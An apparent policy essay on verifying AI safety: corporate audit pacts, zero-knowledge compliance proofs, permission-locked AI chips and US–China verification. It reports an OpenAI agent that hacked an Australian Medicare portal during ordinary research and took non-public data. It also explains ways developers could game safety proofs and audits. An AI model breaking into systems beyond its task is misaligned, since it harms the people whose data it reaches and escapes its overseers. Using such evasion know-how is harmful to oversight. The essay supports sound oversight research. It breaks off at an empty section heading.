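The US government has so far let AI companies decide who audits them and what the auditors examine. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page pact on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Most other coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

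*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

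Each company picks its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the pact for not defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results support her criticism.

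At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, so they can hire the auditor a month before they finish writing the standards the auditor will apply. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

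The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers that Mascellino describes includes disclosing their findings to the public. The pact is also not legally binding on the companies. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves open that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The pact gives an outsider a share in two of the four powers of oversight, seeing and judging, and the company chooses that outsider. The company also writes its own standards and decides what to do if it fails to meet them. This avoids creating a powerful government inspector but leaves the power with the developers, an outcome Howard feared at least as much.

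The pact may still do some good, because directors who have received an unfavorable report can't easily claim ignorance in court later. But this also gives a company a reason to hire an auditor who is unlikely to write an unfavorable report, much as the lawsuits against OpenAI give chatbot companies a reason not to look for dangerous users.

### A legal right to ask

Beers and Toner point to a bill that would take the veto away from companies. US senators proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 for social media. Researchers would submit their projects to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and if it approved a project, the company would have to provide the information. Beers and Toner also want a legal "safe harbour" to prevent companies from suing people who audit their AI systems or suspending their accounts.

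Under the White House pact, a company that dislikes its auditor's questions can hire a different auditor next year. Under the bill, the researcher wouldn't work for the company or need its permission. PySyft would make such a law easier to defend, because a company couldn't object that researchers would see its users' data. The bill would need to be extended to AI developers, and it would rely on researchers to volunteer, so nobody would check for a danger unless a researcher proposed studying it.

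The bill would also let a federal agency decide which questions deserve an answer. The president appoints the agency's director and could pressure the agency to choose projects to protect a friendly company or harass a hostile one, which would put the verifier under the government's control instead of the developer's.

Several bodies could share the decision, but they shouldn't all have to consent, as the agencies in the tower search do. That search requires every agency's consent because its designers wanted to make it hard to look into people's lives. The same rule would make it easy to block an audit of a powerful company. Suppose the science agency, a court and a council of universities each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured. If all three must approve a test, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is captured and can block it. If any one of them can approve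 it, the test can be blocked only if all three are captured, which has a one in 1,000 chance.

If any single body can approve a test on its own, a careless or corrupt one might approve a program that copies out the weights. The company would therefore still need a right to object that a program leaks secrets, and an engineer who doesn't work for the company would decide whether it does.

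## Zero-knowledge compliance proofs: what a valid proof leaves hidden

An AI developer that doesn't want to give outsiders' programs access to its model could run the safety tests itself and prove the results. With a zero-knowledge proof, a regulator could check those results without seeing the model or relying on a chip maker's keys. South proposes such proofs for tests of a model's performance and fairness. A regulator might also accept one as evidence that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

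### Refusing 950 requests

Suppose a law requires chatbots to refuse at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. An outside laboratory then writes 1,000 dangerous requests, publishes a commitment to them and gives them to the developer, which needs them to produce the proof. The developer can't train the model to pass the test because it has already committed to the model.

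The developer runs the test, and a marking program, R, scores each reply as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The developer then proves that it has a model M and requests q₁ to q₁₀₀₀ that match the two commitments and satisfy

R(q₁, M(q₁)) + R(q₂, M(q₂)) + … + R(q₁₀₀₀, M(q₁₀₀₀)) ≥ 950.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains how such proofs work. Software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications, keeping only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, and uses lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form. It turns the record of every step into a curve and commits to it. The verifier checks a few random points on the curve. A few are enough because two different curves of degree d meet at no more than d points, so a single false step changes the curve almost everywhere. If the degree is a million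 and the prime has 77 digits, one random check has at most about a one in 10^70 chance of missing the false step.

The verifier learns from a valid proof that the sealed model refused at least 950 of the 1,000 sealed requests, by R's count. It doesn't learn the exact number of refusals or which requests the model answered. Suppose 50 of the requests ask for help with biological weapons and the other 950 with fraud. A model that refuses all the fraud requests but helps with all the weapons requests would pass. The regulator could set a separate threshold for each topic, but it would have to think of that beforehand.

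### What a proof costs

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system called ZKMLOps to organise audits of this kind. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores were produced by the model it declared from approved inputs. The bank commits to the model and the inputs and sends the auditor a proof, without revealing the model or the data behind it.

On an Apple workstation, the proof for a credit model with about 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds and checking it took 0.15 seconds, which is fast enough for an occasional audit. But the model produces a score without a proof in 6.7 millionths of a second, so proving it takes roughly 100,000 times as long. The largest model tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million parameters, took 7.8 seconds. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 model in OpenMined's first enclave trial, has about 124 million parameters.

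A chatbot also repeats its calculation for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Priveri, a method that hides test inputs among the real ones. It needs less computation than a full proof but gives weaker assurance. Priveri took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with a model of 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 replies of 100 tokens each would take about 26 days. Researchers have extended full proofs to large language models, and the computation required will probably fall, but a more efficient proof wouldn't give the regulator any more information.

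Scaramuzza and colleagues write that a zero-knowledge audit "relocates" the need for trust rather than eliminating it. The auditor still has to find out where the approved inputs came from, whether the proved statement matches what the regulator requires, and whether the company is running the model it sealed.

### Easy requests and second attempts

Suppose the developer, rather than the laboratory, writes the 1,000 requests. Its model refuses only 80 per cent of dangerous requests, so the developer tries 10,000 and finds 8,000 that the model refuses. It seals 950 of those together with 50 that the model answers, and produces a valid proof. The regulator sees only a commitment, which looks the same whether the requests are hard or easy.

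Even if the laboratory is honest, the developer could repeat the test until the model passes. Suppose the model refuses 94 per cent of dangerous requests, just short of the limit, and the laboratory draws a new random set for each test. The model has about a one in ten chance of refusing at least 950 of them by luck. If the developer can take the test ten times and publish only a success, it has about a 65 per cent chance of getting a valid proof. To prevent this, the regulator could make developers register each attempt in a transparency log before it starts, so that anyone could see if a result was missing.

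### The model that customers get

A developer could also prove that one model refuses dangerous requests and then give its customers a less restrictive one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. To close the gap, they suggest using a signed report from an enclave to show that the server is running the sealed model. Combining the proof with this report is sensible, but the regulator would again have to rely on the chip makers' keys.

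The developer could also use spot checks, keeping a sealed record of every chat and proving that a random one in 1,000 came from the approved model. If it used a different model for 5,000 chats, the checks would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used a different model only for a journalist's 20 chats, the chance would be 2 per cent.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

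An AI model can cause harm in response to an ordinary request. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

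No laboratory would include a question about medical spending in a set of dangerous requests, because a useful model should answer it. A model could refuse all 1,000 requests in the test and still do what this agent did. The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a proof about a public model wouldn't have covered it. A regulator can now add a test for agents that break into websites during ordinary research, but only because it knows about cases like this one.

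### When a person has to mark the answers

The marking program is another weak point. A reply might begin with a refusal and then give half the recipe, and it may take a biologist to recognise the danger. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether a proof can remain zero-knowledge when the check depends on something outside the computer, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment.

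They represent the expert or experiment as an "oracle", f, which answers questions but can't be copied into a program. The prover has secret data w and makes a public claim x. It wants to convince the verifier that an agreed check, D, accepts them with the oracle's help:

D^f(x, w) = 1.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every check of this kind, even if the prover and verifier can take much longer than the check itself.

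Their argument is easiest to follow with a simplified version of one of their examples. A company claims to have a secret molecule that passes ten laboratory tests. There are 1,024 possible molecules, and each has an even chance of passing each test, so about 37 per cent of the time no molecule passes all ten. When that happens, a cheat can pick a molecule at random, invent ten passes for it and then follow the honest procedure exactly. It sends the same messages that an honest company would send if the results were real. The verifier can catch the cheat only by asking the laboratory to test that molecule, which it can't do without knowing what the molecule is. Any method that catches cheats must therefore also reveal honest companies' molecules. (In the actual theorem there are far too many molecules for the verifier to test them all.)

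The same limit applies to debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. If both systems know the secret, either can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together can learn as much as the verifier could.

The theorem describes a worst case in which the oracle's answers are random, whereas a biologist's judgements follow patterns that a program might partly learn. It also doesn't apply to checks that a program can carry out entirely, such as counting refusals with R. Regulators therefore have a reason to prefer crude tests that a program can mark, because the results are easier to prove in secret than those of careful tests that need an expert.

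Chiesa and colleagues also found a workaround. If the biologist signs each of her verdicts with a cryptographic key, the developer can prove that it has 950 signed verdicts of "harmless" without showing the regulator the replies. But the biologist has to read the replies, and everyone else has to trust her to judge them honestly and keep her key safe. The regulator learns less than it would in an ordinary audit, but the biologist has as much power over the verdict as any auditor and needs to be just as independent.

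### Choosing what to prove

A company that chooses which statement to prove can mislead people without proving anything false. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when a selective account makes an unfair model look fair. For example, a company might explain its model with a few simple rules that match most of the model's decisions but leave out the discriminatory ones.

A bank could do something similar with a proof. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 600 of the men and 800 of the women are reliable borrowers. The bank lends to all 600 reliable men but only 600 of the reliable women. It can truthfully prove that it lends to 60 per cent of the applicants of each sex, while choosing not to disclose that it turned away a quarter of the reliable women and none of the reliable men.

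If the bank published its decisions and the applicants' records, a journalist could work out the second figure, but the applicants would lose their privacy. A zero-knowledge proof protects their privacy, but it also stops anyone from using the bank's evidence to calculate a less flattering number. The regulator could demand proof of both figures, but it would still have to decide which matters more. A bank that lent to every reliable applicant would approve 60 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women, so it would fail the test of equal approval rates.

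### A certificate instead of documents

Companies that can no longer cite trade secrets to keep investigators out might also cite proofs instead. When a regulator asked for safety records, a developer could send a proof and argue that the regulator no longer needs the records. It could also lobby for a law that treats a valid proof as full compliance.

Investigators often need to request documents before they know exactly what they are looking for. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes them as part of an investigation that began in the summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about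 security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. To find out whether a company did so, the agency's lawyers have to compare what the company told the public with what its staff knew, and they can't learn what staff knew from a refusal rate.

The Medicare breach is a good example of what documents can reveal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

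*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about OpenAI's delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the Medicare portal breach and for its response to it. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament.

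Many of the details came out only in November, when the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of an opposition-minded senator, Fatima Payman. According to Information Age, the messages showed that government staff had worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready to. Nobody could have written this into a specification beforehand, and neither OpenAI nor the government had much reason to volunteer it.

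Open-ended demands also put users' privacy at serious risk. In 2006, the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, according to a Stanford Center for Internet and Society post about giving researchers access to social media data. Reporters quickly identified one user from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually more revealing than searches, so removing names from them before giving them to investigators wouldn't protect people much.

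An agency that can demand almost any document can also use that power for political ends. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead President Trump's AI task force. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned those investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The timing doesn't prove that the FTC was singling the company out, and people at other AI companies received demands too. But an agency with these powers could use them to punish a company the president disliked, and a narrow proof would give it much less information to use.

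A legislature could use proofs for routine checks, where everybody knows the question in advance, and keep the power to demand documents when there is evidence that something has gone wrong. The law would have to establish that a valid proof never limits an investigation, and let courts reject demands that go too far.

### Is a refusal a confession?

Privacy-preserving proofs can also put pressure on companies and government departments. These organisations have no private life to protect, although they may have legitimate secrets. If an organisation could prove that it obeys a rule without revealing those secrets, and it still refuses, the public has reason to suspect that it is breaking the rule. On this argument, proofs make it harder to use secrecy as an excuse, because an honest organisation loses nothing by agreeing to provide one.

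How suspicious the public should be of a company that refuses to give a proof depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose one company in ten is hiding something, and nine in ten of those refuse. If 30 per cent of honest companies also refuse, the chance that a company that refuses is hiding something is 25 per cent. If only 2 per cent of honest companies refuse, the chance is 83 per cent.

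Zero-knowledge proofs move the world towards the second case by removing one honest reason to refuse, but others remain. A small company might not be able to afford weeks of computing, and any company might think that the test measures the wrong thing. Sometimes an organisation also has a right to withhold the answer itself. If a government asked a newspaper to prove that none of its files came from a certain ministry, the proof wouldn't reveal any files, but an editor might still refuse in order to protect a source.

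The public may also learn very little from a company's agreement to provide a proof. The developer that picked its own 1,000 requests will readily prove that its model refuses them. The argument is therefore most convincing when an independent body has written the question and the proof is inexpensive to produce. In that case, a company that refuses to provide the proof should explain why, and the regulator should be able to demand documents.

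### Provers who test the cryptography

Every such proof also rests on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. The method Scaramuzza and colleagues chose for the bank depends on a harder version of finding the secret exponents in the earlier examples. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could solve it and forge a proof of a false statement. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk because the bank's proof only has to last five to ten years. Proofs based on hash functions should resist quantum computers better, but they are larger and take longer to check.

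On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

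The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or give grounds for thinking that any zero-knowledge proof system is broken. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the companies that would have to give compliance proofs, now know things about widely used cryptography that most of the people checking those proofs would not. They had good reason to withhold details that criminals could use, but an outside auditor who wants to know whether a particular method is still safe may have to ask the company under audit or a government that has promised to keep the secret.

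A regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring proofs based on hash functions. Chiesa and colleagues' method with signed verdicts also needs only hash functions. The regulator could ask for two proofs that rely on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. It should also record every certificate in a public log on the day it arrives, because if someone later learns to forge proofs, a backdated forgery will look exactly like a genuine certificate.

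## AI chips that need permission to run: who can switch them off

Every check described so far still depends on someone acting on the result. If a developer breaks a limit, a regulator must fine the company, sue it or send people to unplug its machines, and a rich or well-connected developer may be able to block all of these. Several researchers want to build enforcement into the chip itself, which would stop when its owner broke a rule or when nobody renewed its permission to run. This would make enforcement quick and hard to resist, which would also make the power to switch off chips valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

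### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the simplest design in his January 2025 essay "d/acc: one year later" (Buterin, 2025). The essay argues for technologies that help people defend themselves without giving central authorities more power. A worldwide off switch seems at odds with that aim, and Buterin would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, starting with its users. He would want the switch only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare for AI that far exceeds human abilities.

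Manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware. Each week three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties, would sign a message, and the hardware would keep running only if it received all three signatures. In simplified form, each machine would check

Sign₁(week 49), Sign₂(week 49), Sign₃(week 49).

The message contains a date but no serial number, owner or country, so the same signatures work on every machine. The institutions could try to punish one company by refusing to send it the signatures, but any customer or rival could forward a copy. Buterin suggests that the machines could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly alter. This would prevent the institutions from secretly giving the signatures to a few favoured companies during a pause.

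He wants the scheme to be all or nothing because he thinks armed forces are the likeliest source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and governments exempt their own forces from safety laws by default. Unlike a law against running AI chips, his signature scheme couldn't exempt armed forces that used the same hardware. He also argues that weekly signatures would be too inconvenient for anyone to extend the scheme to consumer devices. That seems doubtful for any device that is usually online, since it could fetch the signatures automatically.

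A pause would also affect only hardware that contained the extra chip. Suppose every new machine has one from next year, and the world's AI computing power doubles annually. After t years, the older machines provide 1/2^t of the total, which is 10 per cent after about three years and four months and 1 per cent after about six years and eight months. Buterin was planning for the possibility that superintelligent AI was only five years away, so the switch might not be ready in time to do all he wanted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses adding devices to existing chips or changing their built-in software, which could shorten the wait.

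Coinlive quotes a critic who called the plan naive unless military force backed it. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

### A second processor inside the seal

Buterin's hardware can only run or stop. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose FlexHEG, a device that can also check what its owner is computing. They wrote about it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research.

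A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", which sits between the AI chip and the outside world so it can read all data and instructions that go in or out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret key that the device uses to sign its reports. Designers could also have this mechanism destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can trigger it remotely.

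Suppose a developer trains a model on three groups of chips, which perform 4 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations. The guarantee processors sign a receipt for each group's share and add up the receipts to get a total of 9 × 10^24. If an inspector needs to know only whether the run stayed below 10^25 operations, the processors can sign a statement that it did and keep the total private. They can also enforce that limit by blocking any step that would take the run past it.

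Owners could use the devices only to prove things to other people. Governments could instead load rules that every device enforces automatically, or require each device to have a licence that expires. Petrie and colleagues call a general licence requirement "effectively a remote off-switch". The licence has to expire, like Buterin's signatures, because a chip's owner could prevent a stop command from reaching the chip.

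The rules can cover only what the device can measure. If a model is used to find flaws in a bank's software, the guarantee processor can't detect whether the bank or a thief will use the answer. A developer might also get around a size limit by building a large system from several smaller models.

Petrie's co-author David Dalrymple originally proposed a more ambitious plan, in which the chips would enforce every rule without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't work this way. Some rules require human judgement, and inspectors would have to visit the chips to check for tampering, so somebody would have to keep a register of owners and locations.

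### Who signs the rules

The dangers of AI change quickly, so the devices need a way to accept new rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that major states or groups of states approve these rules. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in each device, which would accept only rules that enough approvers had signed. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a device without current rules would lock.

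If k of n key-holders must sign, any k can permit operation, and any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few. If five of nine must sign and four refuse, the other five can still sign.) The last column of the table applies these numbers to Buterin's weekly signatures, assuming that each holder independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign each week, perhaps because of a lost key or a cyberattack.

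| Signatures needed | Holders who can together permit operation | Holders who can together block it | Chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | About 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | About 1 in 6,400 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

The final figure is far too optimistic, because a war or a flaw in shared software could stop several holders at once. But the 14 per cent is a serious problem for Buterin's plan. He chose the same rule under which the cryptographers' election failed when one trustee lost a key, and he would apply it every week to most of the world's AI computing power.

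The numbers in the two middle columns always add up to n + 1, so for a given group of holders, each extra signature required to permit operation reduces by one the number of holders needed to block it. With 3 of 3, the first institution to notice a danger can pause the world's chips without persuading the others, but it can also threaten to do so for its own ends. With 5 of 9, no single institution can carry out that threat, but five have to agree to stop the chips even in a real emergency.

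When the signatures approve new rules instead of another week of operation, requiring unanimity has the opposite effect. Any approver can veto a rule, which prevents most abusive rules but can also block one that everyone urgently needs. The approver least worried about AI therefore sets the safety standard for the rest.

Aarne and Petrie therefore require different numbers of approvals for different decisions. With three approvers, all three would have to sign a new set of rules, but two could extend the current ones. One approver could then block a change without shutting down anyone's chips. This is a clear improvement on using a single threshold for both decisions, although two approvers could still refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted.

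Extensions also create a loophole. If three governments agreed on stricter rules, two of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres, and nothing in the chips there would reveal that stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's key inside a sealed device that numbers everything it signs, so that the device can't approve two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

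### What the designers say about governments

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main protection is to require several major states to sign every rule. Aarne and Petrie add that governments should put the enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices. Governments could also write limits on the use of these features into national laws or constitutions, they suggest.

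Aarne and Petrie also describe a permanent baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could always run any program, since criminals could get that much computing power anyway, and people could keep using models that the authorities had once approved as safe. But mistakes in a baseline that is hard to change would also be hard to fix, and they think a baseline would be hard to include in early versions.

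A permanent limit on future rules would protect people better. For instance, it could forbid any update that made chips report their owners' activities to the authorities. Engineers would have to define "report" precisely enough for a chip to detect every disguised form of it, which Petrie and colleagues think is probably too hard for early devices. Even if engineers managed it, they see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would "tie their own hands".

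They conclude that the best way to achieve the spirit of Dalrymple's plan is probably to let the devices verify claims, and perhaps hold owners to promises they made voluntarily, but never force an update. A government could still pass a law requiring companies to prove claims. But a company would know what it had to prove, and it could refuse and argue its case in court while its chips kept running. With an automatic lock, the owner could argue only after the chips had stopped.

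Petrie and colleagues defend the stronger versions by saying that governments probably won't adopt a worldwide system unless they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. They add that such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway, probably with less privacy. That may be true of a treaty, but the route they sketch to one starts much earlier, with American export controls and companies' own demand for better security. The United States could therefore have controls on chips in many countries long before anyone agreed to share the keys, and sharing them would then mean giving up a power it already held.

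### Who could compel the key-holders

Governments can put pressure on international institutions through their offices and through their staff's families and passports. Under Buterin's 3 of 3 rule, a government that stopped one institution from signing, through a court order or a police raid, would shut down every chip that needed the signatures. To keep the chips running against the institutions' wishes, it would have to compel all three to sign. Choosing one institution without military ties may weaken an army's influence but offers little protection against the police. Nine key holders in nine countries would be much harder to coerce, unless five of those countries belonged to the same alliance.

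A government could also get the manufacturer to leave the lock out of some chips or add a hidden way to open it. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and think a similar weakness in a physical seal might be even harder to find. They propose having representatives of rival states watch the factories and extensively testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to 0.1 per cent for a single sabotaged device, which may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the sealed system.

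Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. But either bloc could shut down the other's chips by triggering a fault it had hidden in its own processor to make the outputs differ, just as any one party can block a decision that requires everyone's signature.

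None of these measures can stop a state with its own chip industry from openly making chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this but point out that the change would be gradual and give other states time to react.

### Everyone or nobody

Licences for individual chips would be useful when chips go missing. If a government reported that 5,000 had disappeared, other governments might suspect it of hiding them in a secret data centre, and they could refuse to renew the licences so that nobody could use those chips. But a government with the same power at home could switch off an opposition newspaper's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect the newspaper if at least one of those states was friendly to it, but it would also let any one of them keep a smuggler's chips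 running.

Buterin's signatures do prevent this kind of selective punishment. Officials couldn't use them against a newspaper without also stopping their own government's AI chips, so they would have little reason to try. For the same reason, the signatures would be no use against a single company that broke the rules, so regulators would still need fines and courts.

A shutdown that applies to everyone would still harm some countries more than others. Suppose one country depends on AI chips for 10 per cent of its income and another for 1 per cent. The second could use its influence over a key-holder to threaten a complete shutdown, knowing it would lose little itself. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock would have even less to lose. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could increase its lead by refusing to sign, which would disable everyone else's chips.

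Rules that apply to every chip can also single somebody out. Aarne and Petrie point out that a large enough majority of states, if it could set the rules, could slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one country. Every device would enforce the same rule, as every iPhone would have carried the same list of banned photos.

All-or-nothing control therefore removes the temptation to punish individuals and companies, but concentrates the danger in rare decisions with enormous consequences. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for an emergency switch if the key-holders are hard to coerce. The 3 of 3 rule fails that condition because someone who wants a shutdown has to control only one key-holder.

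### Location checks in American law

The United States is moving towards a more modest requirement, the location checks in the Chip Security Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, the House of Representatives and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The Senate Banking chair's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law.

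Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the equipment that makes advanced chips.

Supporters want to stop chip smuggling. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale and damaging to export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

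A location check can be fairly private. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a chip's reply reaches a trusted server after t seconds, the chip is at most

d = 300,000 × t / 2

kilometres away. A reply after a hundredth of a second puts it within 1,500 kilometres. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't speed it up, although they could cheat if they copied the chip's secret key to a machine in a permitted country. Petrie and colleagues note that such measurements usually identify only the country. A chip could add a delay of its own, so that its reply only just proved it was in the right region. It could also measure the distance itself and report only that it was somewhere permitted.

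Opponents doubt that the method is ready. They include the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs. Bill Foster, the sponsor who reported Nvidia's private assurances, says the company never put them in writing, according to Newsroom America. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that this software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia is therefore starting to require something close to what its industry group said might not be feasible.

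Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept "periodic" inspections in place of electronic checks. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, and notes that nuclear inspections avoid this problem because they are random or at very short notice.

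As Faisal describes them, none of the three bills would make chips stop working in the wrong place. But a location check becomes a lock if a chip must pass it to run. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever controlled the trusted servers could then decide which places were acceptable, and could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its signals, unless the signals were anonymous. If the Commerce Department chose electronic checks, adding a lock might take little more than a software update. The chips' foreign owners would have no share in the keys, which is the kind of one-sided control Buterin criticises in export rules. He would rather limit everyone equally and have countries cooperate to run the system.

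## A US–China agreement: detecting a violation and acting on it

Most of the leading AI models come from companies in the United States and China. Neither government is likely to accept strict limits on developing such models if the other could secretly ignore them. Each would need a way to check the other without learning its military secrets, its companies' model weights or its citizens' conversations. They would also need a way to respond to cheating, which is a political problem that better cryptography can't solve.

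Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to hold an AI dialogue in November and set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

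Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Both want humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Compliance would also be very hard to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Oxford researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that even five years of serious work would make rules for AI weapons only partly verifiable.

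Some people want the talks to go much further. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. On the Chinese side, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) prefers a more modest plan in which the two countries share safety information while each works on the problem at home.

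### Checking a rival's data centre

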